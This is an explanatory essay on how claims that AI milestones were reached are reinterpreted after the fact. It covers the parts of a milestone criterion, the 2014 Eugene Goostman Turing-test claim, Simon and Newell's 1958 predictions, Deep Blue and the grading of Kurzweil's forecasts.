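# How claims that an AI milestone has been reached are reinterpreted after the fact

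## What a milestone claim contains and how it can be reread

An AI milestone is a stated achievement for artificial intelligence to reach. Examples are defeating the world chess champion, passing the Turing test (in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation) and becoming artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a term with several competing definitions for machines whose abilities are roughly as broad as a person's. People have set such milestones since at least 1950, some carefully, in a survey question or the terms of a bet, and many more in passing, in a lecture or an interview. A milestone's criterion is the condition in its original wording that determines whether AI has reached it. When a promising result appears, someone has to compare it with the criterion and give a verdict, and people who agree about the result can still disagree about the verdict. In 2023 a research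 team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early version of a language model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), people disputed whether what the model had done counted as AGI, but hardly anyone disputed that it had done it.

A forecast becomes right or wrong only when someone grades the milestone in it, and small differences in wording can greatly affect the result. In surveys cited by Aguilera Briones, experts gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but even odds on the full automation of labour only by 2116. Many readers would take those for the same event. The surveys are older than the AI systems of 2026, so the dates matter less here than the 69 years between them. Forecasts of AGI have the same problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026)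 lists several definitions that forecasters use, from doing most human professions as well as a typical human to matching the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", which leaves open which tasks qualify and how many count as "most".

Money can also depend on whether a milestone is judged to have been reached. People bet on milestones, and for years a contract between OpenAI and its investor Microsoft depended on one. In the version Microsoft (2025) described, Microsoft kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI, and the two firms' revenue-sharing agreement ran until a panel of independent experts verified that AGI had arrived. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traced the clause to its end in April 2026, when the companies changed the terms so that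 the payments were "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

People learn how far AI has come from announced milestones, or get the wrong idea from them. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner describes three people who all say "AGI" and believe they mean the same thing. One means a 2025 chatbot with access to tools, another means an AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third means a machine that works exactly like a human brain, including consciousness.

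### The seven parts of a milestone

A fully specified milestone has seven parts:

- the system that is to succeed;
- the task;
- the test conditions, which include the test set-up (the software, tools, prompts, time and computing budget that the system gets) and what the judges know;
- the human comparison group, whose measured performance is the human baseline;
- the threshold, meaning the score or rate at which the criterion counts as met;
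- the deadline;
- the adjudicator, the person or body that decides.

Few milestones come with all seven, so the person who grades one has to supply the rest. Some claims come with almost none. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that when executives of Nvidia and OpenAI declared in September 2026 that AGI was here, neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

Suppose the milestone is "AI translates as well as a human by 2030," and in June 2030 a company publishes a trial of a system that drafts a translation, checks the draft and revises it several times. The system translated 500 German news reports and product manuals into English, and bilingual students translated the same texts. Reviewers hired by the company read each pair without knowing which version was which, and preferred the machine's in 52% of cases. The company announces that AI has reached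 the milestone, which is true as the company reads it. Each row below changes how one part of the milestone is read and keeps the company's reading of the other six. All the figures are invented.

| Part | Company's reading (reached) | Another reading (not reached) |
|---|---|---|
| System | The whole process of drafting, checking and revising | The language model alone, whose first drafts win 41% of pairs |
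| Task | News and manuals, German to English | Most kinds of text in most major languages; the machine loses on novels and on Japanese |
| Test conditions | Students work against the clock without a dictionary | Students get the same time and reference works as the machine, and win |
| Human comparison group | Bilingual students | Professional translators, who win 60% of pairs |
| Threshold | Reviewers prefer the machine at least half the time | The machine makes no more serious errors than the students; it makes twice as many |
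| Deadline | By the end of 2030 | Before 2030 begins |
| Adjudicator | Reviewers hired by the company | An outside panel, which prefers the students' versions |

None of the readings on the right is perverse, and a reasonable person could hold any of those on the left.

Research on real translations produces the same spread of verdicts, sometimes within one data set. Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, asked 15 avid readers to compare published English translations of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels with versions produced by a pipeline of language models. The readers read about 8,000 words of each version without knowing which was which, and at least a day later compared the two passage by passage. They correctly identified the machine's version 17 times out of 30, which is close to chance, so the machine did well if the threshold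 is that readers cannot tell it from a human, though thirty guesses are too few to rule out some real ability to tell. But they chose the human translation in 522 of 772 passage comparisons, so the machine failed if readers must like its version just as much. On whole excerpts the human version led by 19 to 11, a margin that chance could explain. Every automatic scoring method the researchers tried favoured the machine, so using one of these instead of readers as the adjudicator reverses the result.

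The human versions in that study came from professional literary translators, a demanding comparison group. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, had asked about a much easier comparison, with a person "fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation", over most types of text and most popular languages. A machine could reach that milestone even if it lost to the professionals on every novel. With different texts and judges, human translations can rank below machine translations. *REBEAL* (2026) draws on an annual machine-translation competition in which annotators mark errors, and ranks the human reference translations among the competing systems. According to its subtitle, the human references are no longer the best.

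Deciding what counts as "the system" is just as difficult outside translation. In September 2026 the ARC Prize organisation tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which the player has to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. Astra scored 62.7% with the organisation's standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. The AGI Society compares the two figures and also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came out within days of the AGI declarations, but a stronger internal model had found the proof and Astra had only formalised and verified it.

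Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, would test the whole system with its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They admit that this resembles concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. For the human baseline, they propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who get the same instructions and tools as the machine. This baseline still leaves open what score counts as "human level". A headline writer could use the term for a system that beats the sample's median on all ten of the framework's mental faculties, or for one that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten. The reliability threshold can matter even more. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article in the Chinese business press, puts the time that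 Astra can work alone at 12 hours if a 50% success rate is enough, and at 70 minutes if 80% is required.

Aguilera Briones compares a company that certifies its own AGI to a firm that writes the safety standard it must obey. The standard may be sound, but the firm's interest gives outsiders reason to distrust it. The expert panel in the Microsoft contract partly addressed this worry, since OpenAI could no longer settle the question by its own declaration, but it left open the harder question of what the panel should look for.

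### One operation in two directions

Charitable regrading means counting a milestone as reached by reading its criterion more loosely after the result is known. Moving the goalposts means demanding more than the original criterion after a system has met it. Charitable regrading enlarges the set of results that satisfy the criterion to include one that fell outside it, while moving the goalposts shrinks the set to exclude one that fell inside it. The grader can do either by changing any of the seven parts of the claim. For example, replacing professional translators with students enlarges the set, and reversing that change shrinks it.

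Nobody can establish either charge without going back to the original wording. If the wording of the translation milestone was "a professional translator", the company in the example is regrading charitably. If it was "a bilingual student", a critic who brings in professionals is moving the goalposts. The actual wording is only "a human", which does not settle whether r lies in C, so the company and the critic are both filling a gap and neither can prove the charge against the other. Aguilera Briones does, however, accept revisions to a criterion that leave the old version on record and apply only to results that nobody has seen yet.

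Observers report that milestone claims are reread in both directions. George Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) that the field used to redraw the line between human and machine after every advance to keep the two apart, and that the leading AI companies are now trying to erase it. The older and more familiar complaint is that the line keeps moving. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025), Deni Ellis Béchard quotes a friend who thinks that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike, and cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's view that people downgrade a skill to mere mechanism once a machine has it.

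Chess is the standard example, but it fits the definition above rather badly. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, chess became much less prominent in discussions of intelligence. Yet critics accepted that a machine had won at chess, without first demanding a second champion or a longer match. They instead gave up the belief that playing chess at that level takes a mind, which was never part of the criterion.

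### Criterion, prediction and implication

A criterion defines what would count as success. A prediction gives a date by which AI will reach some score, which may be lower than the score the criterion requires. An implication is what people take success to show. In the invented claim that AI will translate as well as a human by 2030, "as well as a human" is a rough criterion, and "by 2030" makes the claim a prediction. The implication is unstated, but it might be that the machine understands both languages or that translators will lose their jobs. Each of the three can fail without the others. If AI first translates that well in 2034, the prediction was wrong, but that doesn't count against the criterion. If AI does so in 2029 and publishers hire more translators than before, the prediction was right but the implication about jobs was wrong.

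Benchmark results are especially likely to be taken to imply more than the scores show. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models from leading conferences. Of the papers, 78% defined the ability being measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured that ability, and 32% compared the results with a human baseline. A company can therefore report an accurate score for "reasoning" and still have little ground for saying that its model reasons. ARC Prize cautions that a top score on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is not proof of AGI.

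AI Snake Oil's 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone* takes the separation further, arguing that a company's declaration of AGI, on any definition, has no implications for businesses, policymakers or safety. That was slightly too strong while Microsoft's contract with OpenAI tied revenue to a verified declaration. But those consequences came from the contract, and would have followed even if the verdict were mistaken.

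The 1950 paper in which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed his test contains all three elements. The criterion was success in an "imitation game", where a judge exchanges text with a person and a machine and must tell which is which. The prediction was that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. The implication was that a machine that does well can think, though the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science stresses that Turing did not take a poor performance as proof that a machine cannot think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats the percentage and the five minutes as adjustable settings of the game, which Turing fixed only to make his prediction. But many later writers have used them as the pass mark, including those who announced in 2014 that a chatbot had passed.

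## Turing's criterion and the first claimed pass, 1950 to 2014

### The game and the prediction

Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a party game in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950). An interrogator in a separate room exchanges typewritten messages with a man and a woman, known only as X and Y, and has to decide which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, for instance by lying about his hair, and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's part. Turing asks whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as when a man and a woman play.

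Turing's criterion is that comparison, so the pass mark is the rate at which men fool interrogators rather than a fixed percentage. If men fool them in 40 games out of 100, a machine has to do so in about 40 as well. Turing sets no time limit and doesn't restrict the topic. In his sample questions, the interrogator asks for a sonnet, a chess move and the sum of two large numbers, and the respondent pauses for half a minute before giving the wrong sum.

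Turing doesn't fix the number of games, and later in the paper he has a man play the woman's part, so readers disagree about whether the machine must pass for a woman or just for a person. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) has the machine pose as a person and compares its results with a separate run of the man-woman game. It uses a three-party Turing test, in which a judge talks with a human and a machine at the same time and must say which is the human. In a 1952 BBC radio broadcast, Turing described a version in which a jury questions one partner at a time. Tests with a single partner are now called two-party tests.

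Turing separately predicted that an average interrogator would be right at most 70% of the time after five minutes. This is a much weaker demand than indistinguishability, because a judge who can't tell the partners apart and has to choose is right half the time, and five minutes is a short time for questioning. Turing was guessing how far engineers would have got by about 2000, and he did not offer that level of play as a substitute for thinking. Strictly speaking, 30% of wrong identifications is a lower pass mark than his criterion's only if men fool interrogators more often than that in the man-woman game. Finding out requires playing that game, but the earlier studies that Temtsin and colleagues reviewed had used fixed benchmarks instead.

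Other writers have simplified the criterion in the opposite direction. In his introduction to a collection of writings on the test, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2004) counts a machine as passing if the interrogator "can do no better than random guessing" after a suitably long conversation. This standard matches Turing's wording if a man can imitate a woman perfectly, and is stricter if he can't.

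### ELIZA, PARRY and a typewriter

People mistook programs for humans long before any program could hold a conversation. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) described a program written at MIT that looked for keywords in what a user typed and applied a stock rule to each. In its best-known role, it played a psychotherapist. When a user typed that her boyfriend had made her come there, ELIZA swapped the pronouns and sent the sentence back. Weizenbaum published the rules partly to dispel the illusion, but he found some users very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human (quoted in The Guardian, 2023). He had not set out to pass Turing's test and, according to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024), did not intend ELIZA as a chatbot.

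Others claimed a pass for it anyway. In *A Turing Test Passed*, an undated typescript, Daniel Bobrow tells a story from Bolt Beranek and Newman, a Massachusetts technology company where someone had left a version of the therapist program running. One Saturday morning a vice-president found the terminal, took it for a link to Bobrow's home, and typed a question about using the computer. The program answered with questions. He grew irritated and typed a demand for a telephone call, but left out the full stop the program needed before it would reply. Infuriated by the silence, he rang Bobrow, woke him up and asked why he was being so snotty.

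Whoever introduced the typescript counted this as one of the first times a computer had passed Turing's test. The vice-president was certainly deceived, but he was not acting as a judge, because he had no idea that a machine might be answering and had no human partner to compare it with.

PARRY, which the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby created in 1972, underwent something closer to a test. It imitated a patient with paranoid schizophrenia, and psychiatrists who compared its transcripts with those of real patients were right only about half the time, no better than guessing. Colby's group called its tests only "Turing-like" because they did not follow either of the games in the 1950 paper. The choice of patient also helped PARRY pass as human, because a psychiatrist who expects paranoia may see a symptom when the patient ignores a question or turns on the questioner, while a judge who expects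 an ordinary speaker might suspect a machine.

In a parody that Shieber attributes to John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", the author claims to have modelled infantile autism using only an electric typewriter. The user types questions, the typewriter hums, and experts supposedly cannot distinguish the transcript from one of a conversation with a real child. A machine has less to do when the person it imitates communicates less, and in the extreme case it can pass by doing nothing.

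### The Royal Society test

Eugene Goostman was a chatbot with the persona of a 13-year-old boy from Odessa in Ukraine. Vladimir Veselov, who developed it with Eugene Demchenko and others, said they chose that age because the boy could claim to know anything, but nobody would be surprised if he didn't. English was not the boy's first language, which excused odd replies.

In June 2012 the program won a contest at Bletchley Park, the wartime code-breaking centre where Turing had worked. It fooled judges 29% of the time according to The Aperiodical, or 28% according to NeuroBanter's *The importance of being Eugene* (2014). The organisers did not count this as a pass. Two of them, Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah, held another contest at the Royal Society in London on 6 and 7 June 2014. The second day was the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death.

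Warwick and Shah (2015) describe the procedure in *Can machines think?*. Thirty judges each played five games, one with each of five programs, for a total of 150 games and 300 conversations. In each game, the judge saw two conversations side by side on a screen and knew that one partner was a human and the other a machine. The organisers cut off both conversations after five minutes, so a judge who divided the time evenly had two and a half minutes with each partner. One of the judges, Luke Hunsberger, estimated that this allowed four or five rounds of chat. The published transcripts support his estimate. One judge who took Eugene for the human had sent it four messages and the real human three.

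Unlike the woman in Turing's game, the hidden humans had no particular reason to help the judges. The organisers asked them only to be themselves and not to reveal who they were. When a judge asked one of them whether he was a computer, he replied, "What do you think?"

Ten of the 30 judges, or 33%, failed to identify Eugene as a machine. Elbot came second with 27%, and Cleverbot came last with 7%. On 8 June the organisers announced a historic first in a University of Reading press release, *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014). They said a computer passes if people mistake it for a human "more than 30% of the time" in a series of five-minute conversations. They did not explain that the 30% came from a forecast, and they left out the man-woman game. A writer for Communications of the ACM who attended the event repeated the phrase "Turing's 30% criterion".

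According to the press release, Eugene convinced 33% of the judges that it was human. This was wrong, but outsiders could not have known it at the time because the organisers were very reluctant to release the transcripts, as NeuroBanter complained. When Warwick and Shah published the ten successful games the following year, it turned out that judges could mark each partner as human, machine or "unsure". In those games, six judges had marked Eugene as human and four as unsure. So only 20% of all the judges mistook the program for a human, too few to pass under the university's own rule.

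Warwick and Shah count the unsure judges because Turing's prediction concerns the chance of a "right identification", and an unsure judge has not made one. That is a fair reading of the phrase. They declined to count three other judges who recognised Eugene as a machine but failed to recognise the human. Including them would have raised the figure to 43%.

Turing's interrogator, however, must say which partner is which and cannot answer "unsure". The natural measure is therefore the win rate, the share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the human. Only two of the 30 judges clearly did that, marking Eugene as human and the human as a machine. One more leaned that way, 20 were right or leaned towards the right answer, and seven gave both partners the same mark. If those seven had chosen at random, the expected win rate would have been 6.5 out of 30, or about 22%. This estimate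 is rough, since judges who know they must choose may think differently, but it is well short of 30%.

### What ten judges out of thirty can establish

Even if all ten judges count, Turing's prediction was about an average interrogator's chance of being right, and a sample of 30 gives only a loose estimate of that chance. The university's rule required more than 30%, so if one fewer judge had been fooled, the result would have been exactly 30% and a failure.

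Take a program whose true rate of fooling judges is exactly 30%, so that it does not deserve to pass under a rule that requires more. If the judges decide independently, the number X who are fooled follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of at least ten is

P(X ≥ 10) = 1 − P(X ≤ 9) ≈ 1 − 0.59 = 0.41.

Such a program would pass about 41% of the time, and one with a true rate of 25% would still pass about 20% of the time.

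Five programs took part, and the organisers would presumably have announced a pass for any of them. Their average score was 20%. If each program had exactly a 20% chance of fooling each judge, and the results were independent, the chance that at least one program would fool ten judges was about 27%. Eugene's score had risen from 29% at Bletchley Park to 33%, but that difference is about one judge in 30, too small to show that the program had improved, although Veselov's team had worked on its dialogue in the meantime.

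### Warwick's case and the critics

In the press release, Warwick answered the expected objection that other programs had already passed by saying that this event had more simultaneous comparisons than any before it, independent verification, and unrestricted conversations. John Barnden, an outside academic from the University of Birmingham, adjudicated. These features made the test more rigorous. Limiting the topics makes a contest much easier for a program with a stock of prepared answers, and Warwick and Shah report from earlier work that three-party tests are harder for machines than two-party ones. One of the judges who marked Eugene as human was an expert on robotics.

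Warwick and Shah have a better textual case than most critics allowed. Five minutes and 70% are the only figures Turing gave for how a judge would perform, and his phrase "average interrogator" fits a panel drawn largely from the public. Warwick and Shah also quote his 1952 broadcast, in which he required the machine to fool "a considerable portion of a jury" with no expertise in machines. A third of a jury could be a considerable portion, but Turing gave no number. The 1950 paper, which the organisers claimed to be following, does contain a standard for comparison, which is the result of the man-woman game. The organisers did not run that game, so the score Eugene had to match is unknown.

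Shieber replied within days that Eugene had not passed Turing's test. His main objection was that passing requires judges to do no better than chance, and they had identified Eugene correctly almost 70% of the time. He also objected to the time limit, and pointed out that the famous sentence is a prediction about a far easier test than the one Turing proposed. ELIZA had arguably fulfilled that prediction some 35 years early. In his view, Eugene relied on ELIZA's methods, such as keyword triggers and vague replies, and used them no more successfully than the entrants in two decades of the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest.

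A simple question could expose the program. In *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked which was bigger, a shoebox or Mount Everest. Eugene replied that it couldn't make a choice right now. Most of the judges at the Royal Society identified it as a program, and many of those who didn't had spent their few messages on the weather, their jobs or where they came from.

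The AI researcher Murray Shanahan applied the organisers' 30% threshold to an older program. In Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*, he observes that PARRY fooled psychiatrists 48% of the time in 1972, so by that threshold it would have passed 42 years before Eugene. The comparison is loose, because the psychiatrists were not playing a five-minute three-party game. However, anyone who dismisses PARRY because of its persona has to explain why Eugene's persona, a boy with imperfect English, is acceptable. Ray Kurzweil had bet that a machine would pass by 2029, but in *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test* (2014), he declined to claim the win.

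Shieber had published his standard ten years before the event, so he did not devise it to exclude Eugene. It still differs from Turing's own wording, since Turing asked for parity with a man imitating a woman and did not require a long conversation. Harnad (2014), in *The Turing Test Is Not A Gallup Poll*, asks for considerably more: a lifelong capacity for conversation indistinguishable from a real pen-pal's. Harnad relies on Turing's remark that a Gallup poll would be absurd, but Turing was rejecting a poll on what the words "machine" and "think" mean. Later in the same paper, Turing suggests using a number of interrogators and compiling statistics on how often they are right.

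The organisers changed five of the seven parts of Turing's milestone. They replaced the threshold of parity with a fixed 30% and dropped the human comparison group, the men who imitate women. They added a time limit and an "unsure" option to the test conditions. They also accepted a narrower task, passing for a child with limited English. Most oddly, they dropped the deadline, even though they took the 30% and the five minutes from a prediction that included one. Turing's prediction was for about fifty years after 1950, or about 2000. If, as the university claimed, no computer had managed this before 2014, his prediction was roughly 14 years too early.

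Warwick and Shah probably did not lower the pass mark to suit Eugene. They describe 30% as a barrier that no program had broken in their tests of 2008 and 2012, and they count the 29% scored in 2012 as a failure. They seem to have misread the prediction before they knew the result, so the misreading is a poorer example of charitable regrading than its reputation suggests. Describing four unsure judges as convinced is a better example, because someone had to make that choice after seeing the scores. In a later post about the 2014 experiment for Cambridge Blog, run by the publisher of their book on the subject, the organisers conceded that it was "not in the sense that Turing would have envisaged".

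## Old predictions graded by their authors and by others, 1958 to 2020

### Simon and Newell's four predictions

Turing died in 1954, long before anyone could grade his prediction. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, lived to grade his own several times. In November 1957 he gave a speech to a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh, which he had written with his colleague Allen Newell. The printed version, Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*, made four predictions for the next ten years:

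- a computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition";
- a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem";
- a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about such programs.

All four predictions have a firm deadline. Only the chess prediction also has a clear threshold, because chess has a champion. The words "important", "considerable" and "most" in the other three leave much to the grader's judgment.

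Two years before the 1967 deadline, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reported in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that a ten-year-old novice had beaten Simon and Newell's chess program in 35 moves, and that no program could play even amateur chess. This assessment soon looked too harsh. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Papert noted with some glee that a machine had beaten Dreyfus while his paper was in press. But no computer was close to winning the championship in 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½ in May 1997, almost 40 years after the speech.

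Deep Blue's win over Kasparov did not strictly meet the criterion, because the match was not for the title. In a mailing-list post, *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, Crocker (1997) argued that Deep Blue would probably have failed in the qualifying rounds, since its makers had built it specifically to beat Kasparov. Most people take Simon to have meant that a computer would beat the best human player, and on that reading he was right about the event but wrong about the date by 30 years. Crocker's reading is fussier, but it doesn't change the criterion after the fact, because the prediction used the word "champion".

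Simon conceded before the 1997 match that his chess prediction had been wrong. In *Herbert A. Simon*, a 1994 interview for Omni magazine, Stewart asked him about AI researchers' rosy predictions. Simon said he had been off "by a factor of four" and that the chess prediction would take 40 years to come true instead of 10. The revised forecast turned out to be right. His excuse for the first was that he had expected a huge increase in work on computer chess, which never came. In his obituary of Simon, *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)*, Gobet recalls that Simon felt vindicated in 1997 and thought the error factor rather small. In an email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called his four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons.

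Simon also used to defend his predictions by saying that science needs them because they galvanise a field, according to a recollection by Hans Berliner reproduced in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*. Berliner, a chess master and programmer, had laughed at the chess prediction when he first heard it. Galvanising a field may be a good reason to make a prediction, but it has no bearing on whether the prediction was correct.

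Simon told Stewart that the other three had all come true within the ten years, apart from a possible quibble over the word "most". He remembered the second as saying that a computer would prove "a significant mathematical theorem", which left out the words "discover" and "new". By Dreyfus's account, a program by Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw had proved 38 theorems from a classic logic textbook by 1957, the year of the speech. Without "new", only the word "significant" separates the prediction from what Newell and Simon had already done.

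Others were also generous in judging whether a program's result was new. Dreyfus quotes the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who praised a geometry program for finding a proof that, in Ashby's view, the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. The proof showed that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, and Dreyfus traced it to Pappus, who lived around AD 300. Simon did not tell Stewart which theorem he had in mind. A much better candidate appeared in 1996, when William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. EQP's proof came about as late as the chess victory, and people had supplied the conjecture.

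The music prediction named critics as the judges. Simon told Stewart that he had played recordings of two computer-composed pieces from the University of Illinois to several professional musicians, without saying what they were. The musicians found the music aesthetically interesting, "so that passed my test". Hiding the composer was good practice, but Simon had chosen the judges himself, and "interesting" is a lower threshold than the prediction's "considerable aesthetic value". Computer music had already met that lower threshold when Simon made the prediction. In the speech, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes at length, he mentions that a competent judge had found the Illinois computer's music aesthetically interesting.

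### Deep Blue and the AI effect

Simon thought it was the public that changed the terms. He complained to Stewart that if you tell people your computer plays pretty good chess, they say, "But can it do hopscotch?" The habit of downgrading a skill once a machine has it is now called the AI effect. The blog post *Happy Deep Blue Day* (2006) repeats a joke among researchers that AI stands for "Almost Implemented", and gives Deep Blue as a great example of the effect.

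A few weeks after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan called chess "the sternest test of our mental faculties" and computers "really quite dumb". Both remarks appear in the same short essay, his half of *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997).

The best case for the complaint rests on consistency. Before 1997, critics had used the machines' bad chess as evidence that they lacked something. Dreyfus argued that human players rely on a "fringe consciousness" that programs do not have, and Papert describes him as explaining why machines could play checkers but not chess. Let H be the hypothesis that digital computers can have the kind of intelligence in question, and W the event that a computer beats the world champion. Probability theory requires that

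P(H) = P(H | W) × P(W) + P(H | not W) × P(not W).

A person's present confidence in H is an average of the confidence they would have after a win and after a failure, weighted by how likely they think each is. If a failure would lower their confidence, a win has to raise it, so a critic who counted the games machines lost in 1960 as evidence against H must count the 1997 victory as evidence for it. For a given drop after a failure, the rise after a win must be larger the more certain the person was that machines would keep losing. If a critic gives a win a 10% chance, and a failure would lower their confidence in H by 2 percentage points, a win has to raise it by 18.

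But the equation applies to someone who learns only that a machine won, and people in 1997 also learned something about how it won. Simon told Stewart that grandmasters seldom consider more than 100 possibilities at once, whereas Deep Blue could examine 200 million positions a second. People who play chess well tend to have memory, planning and judgement that are useful elsewhere, so chess seemed a reasonable proxy for intelligence. Deep Blue showed that a machine could play as well by a very different method, without being able to do much else. Chess was therefore a poor proxy for intelligence in machines, which gave people who had relied on it a legitimate reason to look for a better test. Gobet says Simon was disappointed that brute force had won the match instead of the selective, humanlike search he had spent decades studying.

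The strength of this reply depends on how Deep Blue worked, and in the other half of the 1997 article Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata disputed the usual view that it won by brute force. The machine's speed had doubled since 1996, when it lost its first match with Kasparov. Because it considered only about four or five moves at each turn after discarding the rest, doubling its speed let it look only about log 2 / log 4.5 ≈ 0.46 of one player's move further ahead. Yet the grandmasters who watched saw a change in the quality of its play. Simon and Munakata attributed most of the improvement to chess knowledge, such as a large library of openings and the ability to adjust a piece's value to the kind of position. They still granted that the machine was far behind people in recognising patterns. Dismissing Deep Blue as "mere brute force" was therefore too hasty, although it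 did not play as a person does.

Papert warned in 1968 that people easily slide from asking whether a mechanical chess champion is possible to asking whether it would resemble us inside. Someone who decides after 1997 that only the second question matters may be right, but they also have to withdraw the old argument based on machines' bad chess. By the equation above, machines' failures at a test are evidence only if their successes would be too.

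### Kurzweil's marks and Armstrong's

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who bet that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029, published predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He graded them in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010). Of 147 predictions, he marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. He counted the first two groups as correct, which gave him a score of 86%.

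Kurzweil had already graded the book once. According to *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), an IEEE Spectrum article by the science journalist John Rennie, he said in January 2010 that 102 of its 108 predictions, or 94%, were correct or essentially correct. His second count, made within ten months, included 39 more predictions, and his score was eight points lower.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked other people to grade Kurzweil's predictions. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong 2013) reports the results, and a companion post describes the method. Armstrong divided the predictions into 172 statements and recruited volunteers from the online forum Less Wrong and a Reddit forum on futurology. Nine of the eighteen people who volunteered did the grading. Each got the statements in a different random order and marked as many as they liked as true,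 weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Of their 531 verdicts, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. A second group, from a volunteering website called Youtopia, was harsher, with 30% of its verdicts true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false.

Kurzweil and the volunteers were looking at the same book and the same decade, so a gap of more than 40 points needs explaining.

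Kurzweil himself stresses lateness as the explanation. He had predicted a 20-petaflop supercomputer (20 quadrillion operations a second) by 2009. By his own figures, the fastest machine at the end of 2010 was nearly eight times slower than that, and IBM's 20-petaflop machine would not start work until 2012. He counts predictions as "essentially correct" if he expects them to come true within a year or two, arguing that his critics think he is wrong by decades or centuries. He even applies this to the Turing test bet, saying that if a machine passes in 2033, he will have lost the money but his vision of the future will have been essentially correct. That is fair to say of a vision, but not of a prediction with a date. Kurzweil should accept this distinction, since he says he took up forecasting because most inventions fail through bad timing.

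Predictions that came true late explain little of the gap between Kurzweil's grades and the volunteers'. Only 12 of the 147 predictions are in his "essentially correct" group, and without them he would still have graded 78% as correct. Armstrong also gave him two extra years by telling the volunteers to judge the predictions as of 2011.

How predictions are counted matters somewhat more. One passage in the book says that intelligent roads are in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads are still mostly conventional. Armstrong's list treats this as two statements, and a volunteer who commented on the results had marked the first false and the second true. The passage therefore scores 50%, although it was right only that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Grading a passage as a single prediction can favor its author just as much. Kurzweil predicted that most text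 would be created by dictation to a computer, that keyboards would still be in use, and that dictation software would be far more accurate than human transcribers. He concedes that the main claim was wrong, since most text was not dictated, but marks the whole prediction "partially correct".

By a rough calculation, the two factors together could explain only part of the gap between Kurzweil's score and the volunteers'. Suppose that Armstrong's list is Kurzweil's with some predictions split up, that all 25 additional statements are false, and that predictions that came true late count as wrong. Kurzweil would then have 115 correct out of 172, or 67%, which is still 25 points above the volunteers' score.

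Much of the rest probably comes from how ordinary words are read. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry such as wristwatches, rings, earrings". He marks this correct because people carry music players and phones in their pockets, which he counts as embedding them in clothing, and he cites a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He also predicted that people would "typically" have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He gets close to a dozen by imagining someone at a desk, adding the printer, and pointing out that many devices contain more than one processor. One reader of Armstrong's results remarked that Kurzweil seems to use "typical" for things that are merely unsurprising and "common" for things that are on sale.

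He had predicted that three-dimensional computer chips would be "commonly used" by 2009, and he insists that the prediction was not false. A few paragraphs later in his defence, he cites a forecast that chips made with one leading version of the technique would have 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015.

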